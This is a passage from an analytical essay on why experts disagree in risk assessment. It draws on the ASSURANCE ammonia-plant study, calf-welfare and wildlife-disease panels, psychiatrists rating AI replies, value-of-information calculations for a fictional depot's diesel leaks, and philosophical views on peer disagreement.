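The two extremes for the 10-inch pipe mean one rupture in 50 million years and one in 2,500 years. Lauridsen and colleagues nevertheless found good agreement on the ranking, especially on the most and least likely accidents. If so, a manager who only needs an order of priority could ignore the numbers. Their figures support this only in part. All six teams gave figures for eight of the accidents, which puts them in the following order, with 1 as the most likely:

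| Accident | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 | Team 4 | Team 5 | Team 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship-unloading arm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 4-inch pipe between stores | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 8-inch supply pipe | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Truck-unloading arm | 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4-inch outlet pipe | 4 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 20-inch outlet pipe | 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Pressurised tank | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
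| Truck's tank | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Kendall's W for these rankings is 0.68, while six random rankings would average 0.17. But much of the agreement is about the accidents at the top and bottom of the list. Without the ship-unloading arm, the truck's tank and the 4-inch pipe between the stores, W for the other five accidents is only 0.31, which random rankings would reach about 12% of the time. Removing the accidents that people agree about is bound to lower W. Still, a manager rarely needs six teams to rank a dripping arm above an exploding truck, and help would be most useful in ordering the middle five.

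The 10-inch pipe is missing from this comparison because Team 2 gave no figure for it. Team 4 thought a rupture of this pipe was less likely than any other accident, including a rupture of the truck's tank, while Team 5 thought the pipe rupture was the most likely.

### Where the spread came from

Teams 4 and 5 disagreed about the 10-inch pipe by a factor of more than 3,000, although both assumed that a metre of pipe ruptures about once in 10 million years. Team 4 considered 100 metres of pipe, in use for 20 of the year's 8,760 hours:

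100 × 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ × 20/8,760 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸ ruptures a year.

Team 5 considered 800 metres in constant use:

800 × 8.8 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁵ ruptures a year.

Team 3 had the highest figure, 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, with only 10 metres of pipe. Nearly all of its estimate came from an allowance it had added for something hitting the pipe.

The wording of the question made these differences possible. The French team, which did not need frequencies, supplied the eleven accidents. A description such as "full rupture of the 10-inch pipe downstream of the pump" gives the location of the release, which is enough to work out how far the ammonia will spread. But to estimate a failure rate, an analyst must also decide how many metres of pipe to count.

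The teams therefore recalculated their figures with the same pipe length (10 metres), hours of use and number of deliveries. For the 10-inch pipe, the highest estimate was then only six times the lowest, so most of the original disagreement was not about how often pipes rupture. The new figures could still be wrong, because they all assume that the pipe is in use for 8,000 hours a year. If Team 4 was right that it is in use for 20 hours a year, every revised estimate is 400 times too high. The plant's staff could have settled this, but they had little part in the analysis.

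Shared assumptions helped much less with the two unloading arms, and for three accidents the spread grew. Lauridsen and colleagues say that the teams now mostly differed by one or two orders of magnitude (factors of 10 to 100). They name only the truck-unloading arm as an exception, but the ship-unloading arm and the truck's tank are exceptions too. Team 5's figure for the truck's tank rose more than 600-fold, so the teams no longer agreed that this was the least likely accident.

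Most of the remaining spread for the truck-unloading arm comes from Team 3. Without it, the highest estimate would be 40 times the lowest instead of 14,000 times. The team considered four ways the connection could fail: the arm breaks, the truck moves by accident, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Published failure rates covered only the broken arm, so the team had to guess the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. Lauridsen and colleagues call the estimate exceptionally pessimistic. It may be, but drivers do sometimes move off too early, and a published rate for broken arms doesn't include those accidents. Discarding the estimate would improve agreement, but it would exclude the team that listed the most causes.

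Teams sometimes disagreed even when they used published data. Teams 1 and 2 used the same source for the refrigerated tank but took figures from it that differed by a factor of 50. Team 1 had classed the tank as having a protective outer shell, and Team 2 as "full containment", a safer design. In other cases, teams used different databases, some left out valves and flanges, or some multiplied a standard rate to allow for vibration and corrosion.

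The teams also disagreed about what would happen after an accident. They calculated how far away the ammonia would still be concentrated enough to kill about 1% of people exposed for half an hour. For a ruptured ship's tank in unfavourable weather, their answers ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. Liquid ammonia that spills on water partly dissolves and partly evaporates, and the teams' assumptions about how much would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%. Nobody knew enough about this process to say who was right. For the refrigerated tank, the teams disagreed mainly because they interpreted "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some took it to mean that the whole contents escaped at once, others that the inner tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, and one that 40% of the roof failed.

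These differences could change a planning decision. Dutch rules for new installations limit the risk that an accident kills a person who is always at a given spot to one in a million a year. Five teams produced comparable maps of this risk, and the average radius of the zone exceeding the limit ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres. Houses built one kilometre from the plant would be inside the zone according to three of the teams and outside it according to the other two.

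### Seven sources of disagreement

Lauridsen and colleagues could find causes because they had each team's calculations, but studies that record only the answers can't. For *Do experts agree when assessing risks?* (2016), Karanikas and Kaspers worked with a large European airline and had ten accident investigators assess 12 real events. The investigators gave the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the level of risk for each event, and their agreement was low to moderate. In a separate exercise, Karanikas and Kaspers used software to weight the judgements of 14 experienced pilots and found only four who could reliably serve as experts. They conclude that airlines should not confuse experience with expertise and should train staff in methods of expert judgement. Training may help, but low agreement could have many causes. For example, two investigators who give different "worst outcomes"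 for a near miss may know different things, or one may be willing to imagine a longer run of bad luck.

At least seven things can make experts disagree, and what removes one of them may do nothing about another.

| Source of disagreement | Clearer definitions | Shared information | Averaging | Outcome data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of words | Remove it | No help | No help | No help |
| Boundaries of the question | Remove it | Helps if the boundary is a fact about the site | No help | No help |
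| Information | No help | Removes it | Helps a little | Remove it |
| Causal models | No help | Sometimes helps | Helps if errors fall on both sides | Remove it, if events are common enough |
| Bias | No help | Seldom helps | Helps only if biases cancel | Reveal it and allow a correction |
| Random noise | Help a little | No help | Reduces it | Measure it but don't remove it |
| Values | Can only hide it | Helps if people have misjudged the facts | Produces a compromise | No help |

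### Words and questions

Experts who disagree only about words expect the same thing but describe it differently. The two ASSURANCE teams with opposite ideas of "probable" could have had the same frequency in mind. Asking for numbers removes this problem, and a published scale that ties each word to a range of frequencies works nearly as well. Averaging the words makes the problem worse, because the average of one team's "probable" and another's "very improbable" has no meaning on either team's scale.

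A disagreement about the boundaries of the question is harder to notice, since the experts may give precise numbers for different things. The length of the 10-inch pipe is one example, and a survey of calf welfare contains another. *Expert opinion as 'validation' of risk assessment applied to calf welfare* (Bracke, Edwards and colleagues, 2008) reports a survey sent to 38 experts who had contributed to a European Food Safety Authority report on intensively reared calves or whose work it cited. The 24 who replied were vets, ethologists (scientists who study animal behaviour) or both. They scored 18 hazards and 11 housing systems from 0 to 10, and several complained that the descriptions were vague.

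The experts rated underfeeding the most important hazard, with a median score of 9, whereas the Authority's report had classed its risk as negligible. The two answers are compatible, because underfeeding is terrible for a calf but rare on farms that want their calves to grow as fast as possible. The survey had the experts rate each hazard's importance but did not specify whether to take its frequency into account. Similarly, if the depot's manager asks which leak is "most important", the safety officer may name the worst one and the fitter the most common one, and both may be right.

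More data can't settle this kind of disagreement, because each expert may already be right about the question they had in mind. Someone has to choose the question, and the manager could do so before asking for a ranking by specifying the tank, the pipework, the coming year, and whether a drip that stays in the tray counts as a leak.

### Information and causal models

Experts sometimes disagree because one knows a fact that another doesn't, such as how many hours a year a pipe is in use or what kind of wall surrounds a tank. Sharing that fact should resolve the disagreement. Averaging their judgements is a poor substitute, because it gives an expert who has guessed the same weight as one who has seen the drawings.

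Experts with the same facts can still disagree about cause and effect. In *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*, Ewen, Canessa and colleagues (2026) studied a plan to release 20 Guam kingfishers on Palmyra Atoll in the Pacific. The species had been extinct in the wild since about 1988, and the birds came from zoos, where they might have picked up diseases from other animals. Seven experts considered seven pathogens and three levels of protection against infection. They estimated how likely a bird was to arrive infected, how many birds would die as a result, and, for some pathogens, whether the disease would cause an outbreak in other species or establish itself on the atoll.

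All seven experts received the same briefing on each pathogen and followed the IDEA protocol, giving private estimates before and after a discussion. The researchers measured scatter by taking every pair of experts and dividing the difference between their best guesses by the average of the two. On this measure, guesses of 10% and 30% differ by 100%, and guesses of 10% and 40% by 120%. The maximum is 200%.

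After the discussion, the average difference ranged from 84% to 169%, depending on the quantity. It had grown for nine of the 20 quantities, shrunk for seven and stayed the same for four. It changed most for deaths from West Nile virus, rising from 69% to 120%. Across all 20 quantities, the mean change was an increase of about five percentage points, but the median change was zero.

Ewen and colleagues think the discussion should have cleared up most misunderstandings about words, so the remaining differences probably reflect different mental models of how the diseases work. This is plausible because an expert who is asked whether a disease will establish itself on an atoll has to imagine a chain of events: an infected bird arrives, a mosquito bites it, the mosquito bites another bird, and so on. Two experts can disagree about each step. However, the researchers did not test this explanation,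 and the experts had no formal training in giving such estimates, which may have added to the scatter.

The discussion may have helped even though the scatter rose. If the experts had first agreed because they had all overlooked the same thing, hearing about it could move their answers apart and make some of them more accurate. Only outcomes can show whether that happened, and in principle they would also show which model is right. But experts can learn little about the probability of a rare outbreak from 20 birds on one island, or about truck strikes from the depot's log. They can still narrow such a disagreement by finding the link in the chain where they differ and testing it. For example, chemists can spill a small amount of ammonia on water and measure how much evaporates, without waiting for a ship to rupture.

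### Bias and noise

Some experts give consistently higher estimates than others. In ASSURANCE, Team 3 gave the highest frequency for nine of the eleven accidents, which is very unlikely to have happened by chance. Team 3 may have been biased, or the other teams may have left out real causes of failure. Either way, a consistent difference in level explains how experts' numbers can vary widely while their rankings agree. Team 3's estimates for the eight accidents in the ranking were up to 90 times Team 4's, yet the two teams' rankings differ only in the order of two neighbouring accidents.

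Bracke and colleagues may have measured this sort of difference by mistake. They report a Kendall's W for the hazard scores of 0.18 for all the experts, 0.11 for the ethologists, 0.09 for the vets and 0.34 for those with both backgrounds. These values seem to indicate very poor agreement, but they don't fit the published p-values. If m experts rank n hazards at random, m(n − 1)W approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For nine ethologists and 18 hazards, a W of 0.11 gives a p-value of about 0.47, but the paper reports 0.04. The published p-values do fit if the calculation treated the hazards as the judges and the experts as the items being ranked. W would then measure how consistently some experts gave higher scores than others, and would be almost no guide to whether they agreed on which hazards matter most. The hazards' median scores ranged from 4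 to 9, so agreement may have been better than the low W values suggest.

Experts also tend to be too sure of their own figures. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread of the teams' estimates. At least some of those ranges must have missed the true value. A manager who had hired only one team would have had no reason to doubt its narrow range.

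Random noise is the variation that arises when an expert would answer the same question differently on another day for no good reason. The kingfisher experts answered the same questions twice, but the discussion in between gave them reasons to change their minds, so their two sets of answers don't show how much of the scatter was random. Ewen and colleagues use "noise" to mean the total scatter, whatever its cause. An analyst can measure the random part with little extra work by hiding a few repeated cases in a long questionnaire. If the random part is large, averaging will help.

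Averaging works less well when experts differ consistently, as a study of three psychiatrists shows. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had four AI models reply to 90 invented messages about mental health problems. After practising with the scales together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists separately rated all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm. The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor agreement.

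This measure can be low just because the cases are similar, so a low value may overstate the disagreement. But the psychiatrists did disagree, and mostly in one direction. Psychiatrist A gave a higher score than psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in 15%. The psychiatrists differed more over replies about suicide (an average deviation of 0.60 points) than over replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) (0.46 points).

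Reliability was lowest for "boundaries", meaning how clear a reply was about the limits of what an AI can offer. The intraclass correlation was 0.087 for one psychiatrist and 0.22 for the average of three. For the average of k raters, the formula is

reliability = k × 0.087 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.087),

so it would take about 32 psychiatrists to reach 0.75, the usual threshold for "excellent". Even then, the result would only be a stable average of whatever standards those 32 people happened to hold.

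### Values

The psychiatrists had different standards on boundaries. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2, including 163 of the 170 that A scored as 4. In interviews, C explained that a reply earned a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the two hold different values about the proper role of AI, and that neither averaging nor better measurement would resolve the conflict.

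They are right about averaging, since a score of 3 matches neither psychiatrist's view, but their claim about measurement needs qualifying. A clearer scale could easily make the scores agree, for example by requiring an explicit reminder for any score above 2. However, whoever wrote that rule would have decided the question in C's favour, and the high agreement would hide that A still objected.

Part of the dispute may also be factual. C worried about isolated users who might not know where else to turn, and A might accept a stricter rule if a trial showed that reminders led more people to seek help. If a trial showed that reminders made some users safer but drove others away, A and C might still disagree about which group matters more, and the results could not resolve that disagreement.

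The calf survey contains a similar mixture. Vets gave a median score of 6 out of 10 to "baby boxes", the narrow crates in which some farms keep a single calf, while ethologists gave them 0. Bracke and colleagues suggest that vets may give more weight to health and hygiene, which individual housing can improve, and ethologists to natural behaviour, which it prevents. The groups disagreed even though the questionnaire defined welfare as what matters to the animals from their own point of view. Farmers can count infections in calves kept alone and in groups, and researchers can study how hard a calf will work to reach company. Those results might bring the scores closer, but they would not determine how much weight to give health relative to social contact.

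An analyst can tell disagreements about values from disagreements about facts by asking about each separately. The depot's experts could estimate how often each cause will release diesel, how much will escape and how many people it will injure, without ranking anything. If their estimates agree but their rankings don't, the dispute is about values. A log of leaks will not settle it, and the manager will have to decide how much diesel in the drains is as bad as one injured driver.

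## When disagreement justifies a statistical study

A study that would settle a factual disagreement between experts may not be worth doing. It costs money and takes time, and it helps only if it leads the manager to a better choice. Decision analysts call the expected improvement the value of information. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) explains how to calculate it before the study starts.

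### A worked example

Suppose a company owns many depots and has 100 leaks a year, each costing 10,000 euros. Every leak comes from either overfilling (cause A) or corrosion (cause B). The company can afford to fix only one cause, and fixing it would prevent all the leaks from that cause. Half of the company's experts say that A produces 60% of the leaks, and the other half say 40%. The manager has no reason to trust one group more than the other, so treats them as equally likely to be right.

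If the manager fixes A now, the company saves 600,000 euros a year if the first group is right and 400,000 if the second is, an average of 500,000. Fixing B has the same expected saving. If the manager could find out which group was right and then choose, the company would save 600,000 either way. The difference, 100,000 euros, is the expected value of perfect information:

EVPI = E[maxₐ U(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[U(a, θ)]

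Here θ is the unknown fact, a is the action, U is how much the action saves, and E is an average over everything the manager thinks θ could be. In the first term the manager picks the best action after learning θ, and in the second the manager picks before learning it. *Using social values in the prioritization of research* credits the measure to the decision theorists Raiffa and Schlaifer. The measure is an upper limit on a study's value, because no study can do more than make the manager certain of θ.

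A realistic study would be to take 25 past leaks, work out the cause of each, and fix whichever cause produced more of them. If an investigator classifies every leak correctly, the cause that really produces 60% of leaks will be in the majority about 85% of the time. The expected saving is then

0.846 × 600,000 + 0.154 × 400,000 ≈ 569,000 euros.

This is 69,000 more than choosing now, so the expected value of this sample information is 69,000 euros. The formula is the same as for EVPI, except that the manager learns the study's result x instead of θ itself:

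EVSI = E[maxₐ E(U(a, θ) | x)] − maxₐ E[U(a, θ)]

Jackson and colleagues subtract the cost of the study from this figure to get the study's net benefit, and choose the sample size with the highest net benefit. The last column below assumes that classifying a leak costs 1,000 euros.

| Leaks classified | Chance of picking the larger cause | Value of the sample (euros) | Value minus cost (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
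| 1 | 60% | 20,000 | 19,000 |
| 5 | 68% | 37,000 | 32,000 |
| 25 | 85% | 69,000 | 44,000 |
| 51 | 93% | 85,000 | 34,000 |
| 101 | 98% | 96,000 | −5,000 |

Examining the first few leaks adds the most value. A sample of 101 leaks would almost certainly identify the larger cause, but it would cost more than it gained.

The figures also depend on how the manager interprets the experts. An even split among experts need not mean a probability of one half, and the truth may lie between the two groups' views. If A's share could be anything from 40% to 60% with equal probability, perfect information is worth only 50,000 euros, because the two causes' shares may be so close that choosing the wrong cause costs little.

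### Wide disagreement, same choice

Now suppose that half the experts say A produces 55% of leaks and the other half say 90%. Their estimates are 35 percentage points apart, compared with 20 before, but they would all fix A. The manager expects to save 725,000 euros by doing so. A study showing which half is right would be worth nothing for this choice, because the manager would fix A either way and the expected saving would not increase.

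The study could still be worth something for a different decision. If fixing A costs 600,000 euros and has to pay for itself within a year, the repair makes a profit if the true share is 90% and loses 50,000 euros if it is 55%. Knowing the true share would avoid that loss half the time, so it is worth 25,000 euros. An analyst therefore has to know which options the manager is choosing between before deciding whether a disagreement matters.

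*Adaptive Management and the Value of Information* (Shea, Tildesley and colleagues, 2014) applies this reasoning to foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of livestock. During the 2001 British outbreak, scientists used three competing models and disagreed about which animals to cull. Shea and colleagues took one of the models and varied how far the infection tends to spread between farms. The table gives the cost, in millions of pounds, of the livestock lost under each policy.

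| Farms on which livestock is culled | Short-range spread | Spread as in 2001 | Long-range spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected farms only | 85 | 5,129 | 284 |
| Infected farms and their dangerous contacts | 55 | 1,901 | 221 |
| The same, plus neighbouring farms | 82 | 1,162 | 378 |
| Infected farms, contacts and all farms within 3 km | 260 | 2,538 | 382 |

(The published table has 221 instead of 378 for neighbouring farms with long-range spread, but the paper's own averages only work with about 378.)

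Culling infected farms and dangerous contacts is the best policy for both short-range and long-range spread, although the lowest costs differ by a factor of four. If those were the only two possibilities, nobody would need to find out which was true. But if the disease spreads as it did in 2001, it is better to cull neighbouring farms too, so learning how it spreads has some value. Shea and colleagues put this value at £45.9 million if the 2001 pattern has a probability of one half and the others a quarter each, and at £61.2 million if all three are equally likely. These are large sums, but they are only 7% and 11% of the expected cost, even though the lowest costs in the three columns differ by a factor of about 20.

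Nicol, Brazill-Boast and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in a much larger analysis, *Quantifying the impact of uncertainty on threat management for biodiversity*, which used experts' estimates to assess 20 threats to 976 threatened species and ecological communities in New South Wales, Australia. They compared managing each threat with doing nothing. Acting on current knowledge would raise a species' persistence, measured from 0 to 100%, by an average of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 12.6 points under perfect knowledge. Most of the extra gain would come from threats such as frequent fires, where experts could not say whether species would do better with or without management. Experts understood invasive plants better, so studying those further would add little.

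Nicol and colleagues also found almost no value in knowing exactly how well managers could suppress a threat. Even slight suppression is better than none, so knowing the exact effect would not change the choice. They point out that this is partly because they compared only two options and left out costs. A manager with money to tackle either foxes or fires, but not both, might benefit greatly from knowing how well each programme works.

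### Agreement on a mistake

A study can also be worth its cost when the experts agree. Suppose all the company's experts say that A produces 60% of leaks, but the manager thinks there is a one-in-five chance that they share a mistake and the true figure is 20%. Fixing A now saves an expected 520,000 euros. With perfect information, the company would save 600,000 if the experts are right and 800,000 if they are wrong, an average of 640,000. Perfect information is therefore worth 120,000 euros, more than when the experts were evenly split. Classifying 25 leaks and fixing whichever source produced most of them would be worth about 95,000.

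The result depends on the manager's one-in-five doubt, which is another judgement. Each percentage point of doubt adds 6,000 euros to the value of perfect information, so a manager who puts the chance of a shared mistake at 2% would pay at most 12,000 euros. The best guide to that chance would be how often similar panels have agreed and been wrong. Without such a record, the manager can at least ask whether the experts had independent reasons. Babycare books that recommended putting babies to sleep on their fronts mostly repeated one another's reasons, and a company that commissions studies only when its experts disagree would never have checked them.

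### Does disagreement predict error?

Managers rarely have a probability that the experts are wrong, so they may use the spread of the experts' answers instead. If two experts' answers are 20 points apart, their errors must add up to at least 20 points, whatever the true value is. But the spread doesn't reflect any error the experts share, so it can predict the error of their average only if the things that make experts disagree also tend to make the whole group wrong.

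Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, tested this with AI forecasters in October 2026. An investment research platform had used ten configurations of Google's Gemini models to predict returns over about three months. The configurations were grouped into seven approaches, such as looking for accounting problems or following economic cycles. Ramdowar compared both the average prediction and a forecast of no price change with the actual returns of 232 assets, mostly shares, in four batches, for a total of 928 outcomes. The errors below are in percentage points.

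| Disagreement among the forecasters | Mean error of their average | Mean error of the no-change forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.31 | 9.89 |
| Second quarter | 13.14 | 13.09 |
| Third quarter | 16.10 | 15.81 |
| Highest quarter | 21.05 | 21.15 |

The forecasters' error doubled as their disagreement rose, but this is weaker evidence than it looks that disagreement predicts error. The error of the no-change forecast, which ignores the forecasters' predictions, rose by just as much. The forecasters disagreed most about assets whose prices had swung widely, which anyone would have found hard to predict. Past price swings were a better guide than disagreement. The quarter of assets with the smallest swings had a mean error of 7.97 points, although this advantage over disagreement almost disappears without the first batch.

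Even for the direction of the forecasts, agreement was not a clear sign of accuracy. When at least six of the seven approaches agreed on whether a price would rise, fall or stay flat, the average prediction had the right direction 53% of the time, compared with 44% when fewer agreed. But when fewer agreed, taking a majority vote instead of an average gave the right direction 54% of the time, so agreement no longer showed a benefit.

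The study's conditions made it hard for disagreement to predict error. The forecasts had almost no correlation with the returns (0.03), so agreement could indicate little skill. Most forecasts were also close to zero, so their errors could not differ much from those of the no-change forecast. All ten configurations came from one family of models, the four periods overlapped, and Ramdowar founded the company that runs the platform. Disagreement among skilled people may well be more informative. The study's useful lesson is that anyone who claims that disagreement predicts error should check whether it predicts the error of a simple rule equally well.

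Evidence from surveys of professional economic forecasters is similarly mixed. In some surveys, each forecaster gives a probability distribution as well as a best guess, so economists can separate each person's own uncertainty from the disagreement between them. The variance of the pooled distribution is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. For example, suppose one forecaster expects inflation of 1.8%, another expects 2.2%, and each has a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Individual uncertainty then contributes 0.36 to the pooled variance, and disagreement contributes only 0.04.

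*Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) found roughly this proportion in survey data, with individual uncertainty making up nine-tenths of the total when inflation was at its target. Anyone who looked only at the spread of best guesses would have missed most of the uncertainty. When inflation was below target, forecasters disagreed more while each remained as confident as before, so their disagreement signalled uncertainty that their individual ranges did not show.

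Disagreement can fall while uncertainty rises. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) presents a model in which forecasters who all rely on old information predict something close to the long-run average. As the information ages, their forecasts converge and become less reliable. The same could happen at a depot where all the experts rely on one ten-year-old inspection of the tank floor.

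Other work does connect disagreement with error. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025), which uses the European Central Bank's survey, cites research by Czudaj suggesting that economic shocks increase both disagreement and error, because experts interpret unexpected events differently. It also warns that moderate disagreement may just reflect a healthy variety of methods. Ramdowar cites Lahiri and Sheng's finding that the spread of forecasts leaves out uncertainty about future shocks that will affect everyone's forecast. Perhaps disagreement is a usable warning sign of error, even though agreement gives little assurance that the forecasts are accurate.

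Even when experts are wrong, a study may not help them. Shea and colleagues distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. Research can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. A study of past leaks could tell experts a lot about the share that overfilling causes, but it would barely help them predict which week the next overfill will happen, even if they disagree widely about it.

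Disagreement may be more useful for deciding which question to study. Tench and Demeester (2026), in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, ran several algorithms that infer cause and effect from data, then let a simulated expert answer a limited number of questions about the results. Asking about points where the algorithms disagreed worked better than choosing questions without regard to disagreement. This result may overstate the benefit, since the simulated expert was right equally often on easy and hard questions. A real expert might be least accurate on the points where others disagree.

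### What disagreement between equals demands

The experts also have to decide how to respond to one another, which philosophers discuss as the problem of peer disagreement. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, counts someone as your peer on a question if you think each of you would be equally likely to be mistaken in a disagreement about it. In Elga's example, you and a peer watch a close horse race, and you think horse A won while your peer thinks horse B did. Elga's "equal weight view" is that you should then think each of you is equally likely to be right.

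Elga argues that when you disagree with someone you had considered an equally good judge, you should not favour your own judgement. Suppose you could reasonably remain 70% confident in your own judgement whenever the two of you disagreed. After 100 disagreements, you would expect to have been right about 70 times, and would absurdly conclude that you were the better judge without having seen a single result. Elga's view does allow for the circumstances of a disagreement. If you calculate that each person owes $28 for a modest dinner and your friend says $280, you can reasonably trust your own answer, because you would have expected beforehand that any answer you found absurd would probably be wrong.

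In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) also thinks experts should move towards each other, and treats disagreement as a chance to correct one's own mistakes. In one example, two doctors examine the same patient and read the same records. One is 65% confident in theory A, which calls for an excruciatingly painful treatment, and the other is 65% confident in theory B, which calls for an incompatible treatment. Christensen thinks the first doctor cannot accept that the colleague's opinion is just as reasonable and still prescribe the painful treatment based on that 65% confidence. The doctor must either believe that the colleague has misjudged the evidence or become less confident.

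Moving towards a colleague's view makes further evidence more valuable. If each treatment saves the patient only when its theory is right, a doctor who stays 65% confident in one theory thinks a decisive test would raise the chance of survival by 35 percentage points, while one who moves to 50% thinks it would raise it by 50 points. An expert who is certain that A causes 60% of the company's leaks would see no point in a study, but would value perfect information at 40,000 euros if only 80% sure, and at 100,000 euros if giving the other group's view equal weight. Elga's argument is also a reason for the experts to check their judgements against outcomes, since comparing opinions cannot show which of them is the better judge.

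Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence the experts started with. Suppose you and a peer see the same data, and you give a hypothesis a probability of 0.2 while your peer gives it 0.8. If you split the difference, you both end up at 0.5, whatever the data show. But if the data support 0.2, Kelly thinks your peer should move further than you. What you should believe depends on all your evidence, including the data and both opinions.

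Kelly thinks that even experts who are right should take their critics into account. In *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006), he argued that a peer's disagreement does not by itself undermine a view you have examined thoroughly, but he later gave up part of that position. In one of his examples, a mathematician finds a correct proof and shows it separately to several colleagues, each of whom says it is unsound. The mathematician should become less confident, because even people who reason correctly can't be certain that they have.

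Kelly's view gives the company a reason to examine the existing evidence before paying for more. One group may have wall-thickness measurements while the other has a general impression of how tanks age, and an independent engineer could notice this in an afternoon. The equal weight view permits such a review, but Kelly's makes it essential. However, people who misread the evidence usually feel as sure of their reading as those who read it correctly. A manager who can't judge the engineering has only the opinions to go on, and Kelly agrees that an outsider who knows only that two equally informed people disagree can reasonably split the difference.

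The two views differ more sharply when experts agree. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.3, but two people misread it and believe 0.7 and 0.9. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.8. Kelly objects that similar mistakes cannot make their confidence reasonable. His view therefore gives more support to a study when a small group agrees on thin evidence. He accepts that agreement among many people can outweigh the original evidence if they reached their conclusions independently.

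Critics of the equal weight view object that it would force people to give up their convictions on almost every controversial subject, an objection Elga takes seriously. This matters less for a manager than for a philosopher, because a manager can be completely undecided between A and B and still expect to save 500,000 euros by fixing one of them. Kelly says that spectators who disagree about a close race should suspend judgement until more evidence becomes available, but diesel continues to leak at the depots during such a wait.

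### When to do the study

A study makes sense only if the experts disagree about a fact or might all be wrong about it. Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018), in *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, require a question to be defined so that someone could, at least in principle, determine its true answer. "What share of last year's leaks over 100 litres began with an overfill?" meets this requirement, but "Which kind of leak matters most?" does not, because the answer depends partly on values.

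The manager should then say what the company would do after each possible result. If the company would do the same thing every time, there is no reason to continue. This check can also rule out a study that is too small. Suppose the manager is 80% sure that A causes 60% of the leaks and 20% sure that it causes 40%. Perfect information is worth 40,000 euros, but classifying three leaks is worth nothing, because even if corrosion caused all three, the manager would still think A was probably the larger cause. It would take at least four leaks, all from corrosion, to change the choice.

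Investigators must also be able to observe the outcome. The sample in the worked example is worth 69,000 euros only if they classify every leak correctly. If they pick the wrong cause one time in five, whichever cause is the true one, the majority among 25 leaks matches the more common cause only 73% of the time, and the sample is worth about 46,000 euros. When the event has rarely happened, as with trucks hitting pipework, they may have no cases to classify.

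The closer the two causes are in frequency, the larger the sample the company needs. If half the experts say A produces 52% of leaks and half say 48%, the company would need data on about 670 leaks, more than six years' worth, to have an 85% chance of identifying the larger cause. The result would be worth only 14,000 euros a year, because the two causes do nearly the same damage, so the manager might as well toss a coin. A large sample is worth collecting when a small difference in percentage has large consequences, as it does when the outcome is a death.

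Finally, the gain has to exceed the cost of the study and of the delay it causes. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* takes this approach to toxicity tests, where a slower test may remove more uncertainty but people remain exposed to the chemical in the meantime. In the company's case, suppose the manager counts one year's savings and fixes nothing until the 25 leaks have been classified. Even if the study were free, a delay of just over six weeks would cancel its entire benefit. If the repair would be useful for five years, the break-even delay would be about seven months.

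The company can avoid some of this loss by acting while it learns. Shea and colleagues recommend choosing the action that looks best now, monitoring the results, and planning in advance to switch if the results favour another. This works best with actions that are easy to reverse. The manager could send supervisors to watch deliveries for three months while an investigator classifies the leaks, then choose a permanent repair. The investigator should use leaks from before the supervisors arrived, because the supervisors will prevent some overfills, which would make corrosion look like the larger cause.

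## What large datasets add, and where they mislead

Classifying 25 leaks was enough for the company because one cause produced half as many leaks again as the other. Many differences are smaller than that and concern rarer events. Suppose the company's own drivers spill diesel in 1.0 of every 1,000 deliveries, and contractors in 1.2. To detect the difference, an analyst needs this many deliveries by each group:

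n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the groups don't differ, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The required sample is about 430,000 deliveries by each group.

A supervisor who watched 5,000 deliveries by each group would see, on average, about five spills by company drivers and six by contractors. By chance, the contractors would look no worse about 44% of the time, however carefully the supervisor watched. A depot with 200 deliveries a year would need 4,300 years to collect enough data to detect the difference reliably. If contractors spilled twice as often as company drivers, 23,500 deliveries by each group would be enough.

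One depot can ignore a difference of 0.2 spills per 1,000 deliveries, but over 10 million deliveries it adds up to 2,000 spills. Small effects matter most to regulators, insurers and large companies, which are also the most able to collect enough data to detect them.

### Counts and rates

People remember accidents much better than uneventful trips, so they can easily mistake a common activity for a dangerous one. Suppose 40% of accidents happen at night. Most accidents then happen by day, but if only 20% of travel is at night, the night rate is much higher:

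(0.40 / 0.20) / (0.60 / 0.80) ≈ 2.7 times the day rate.

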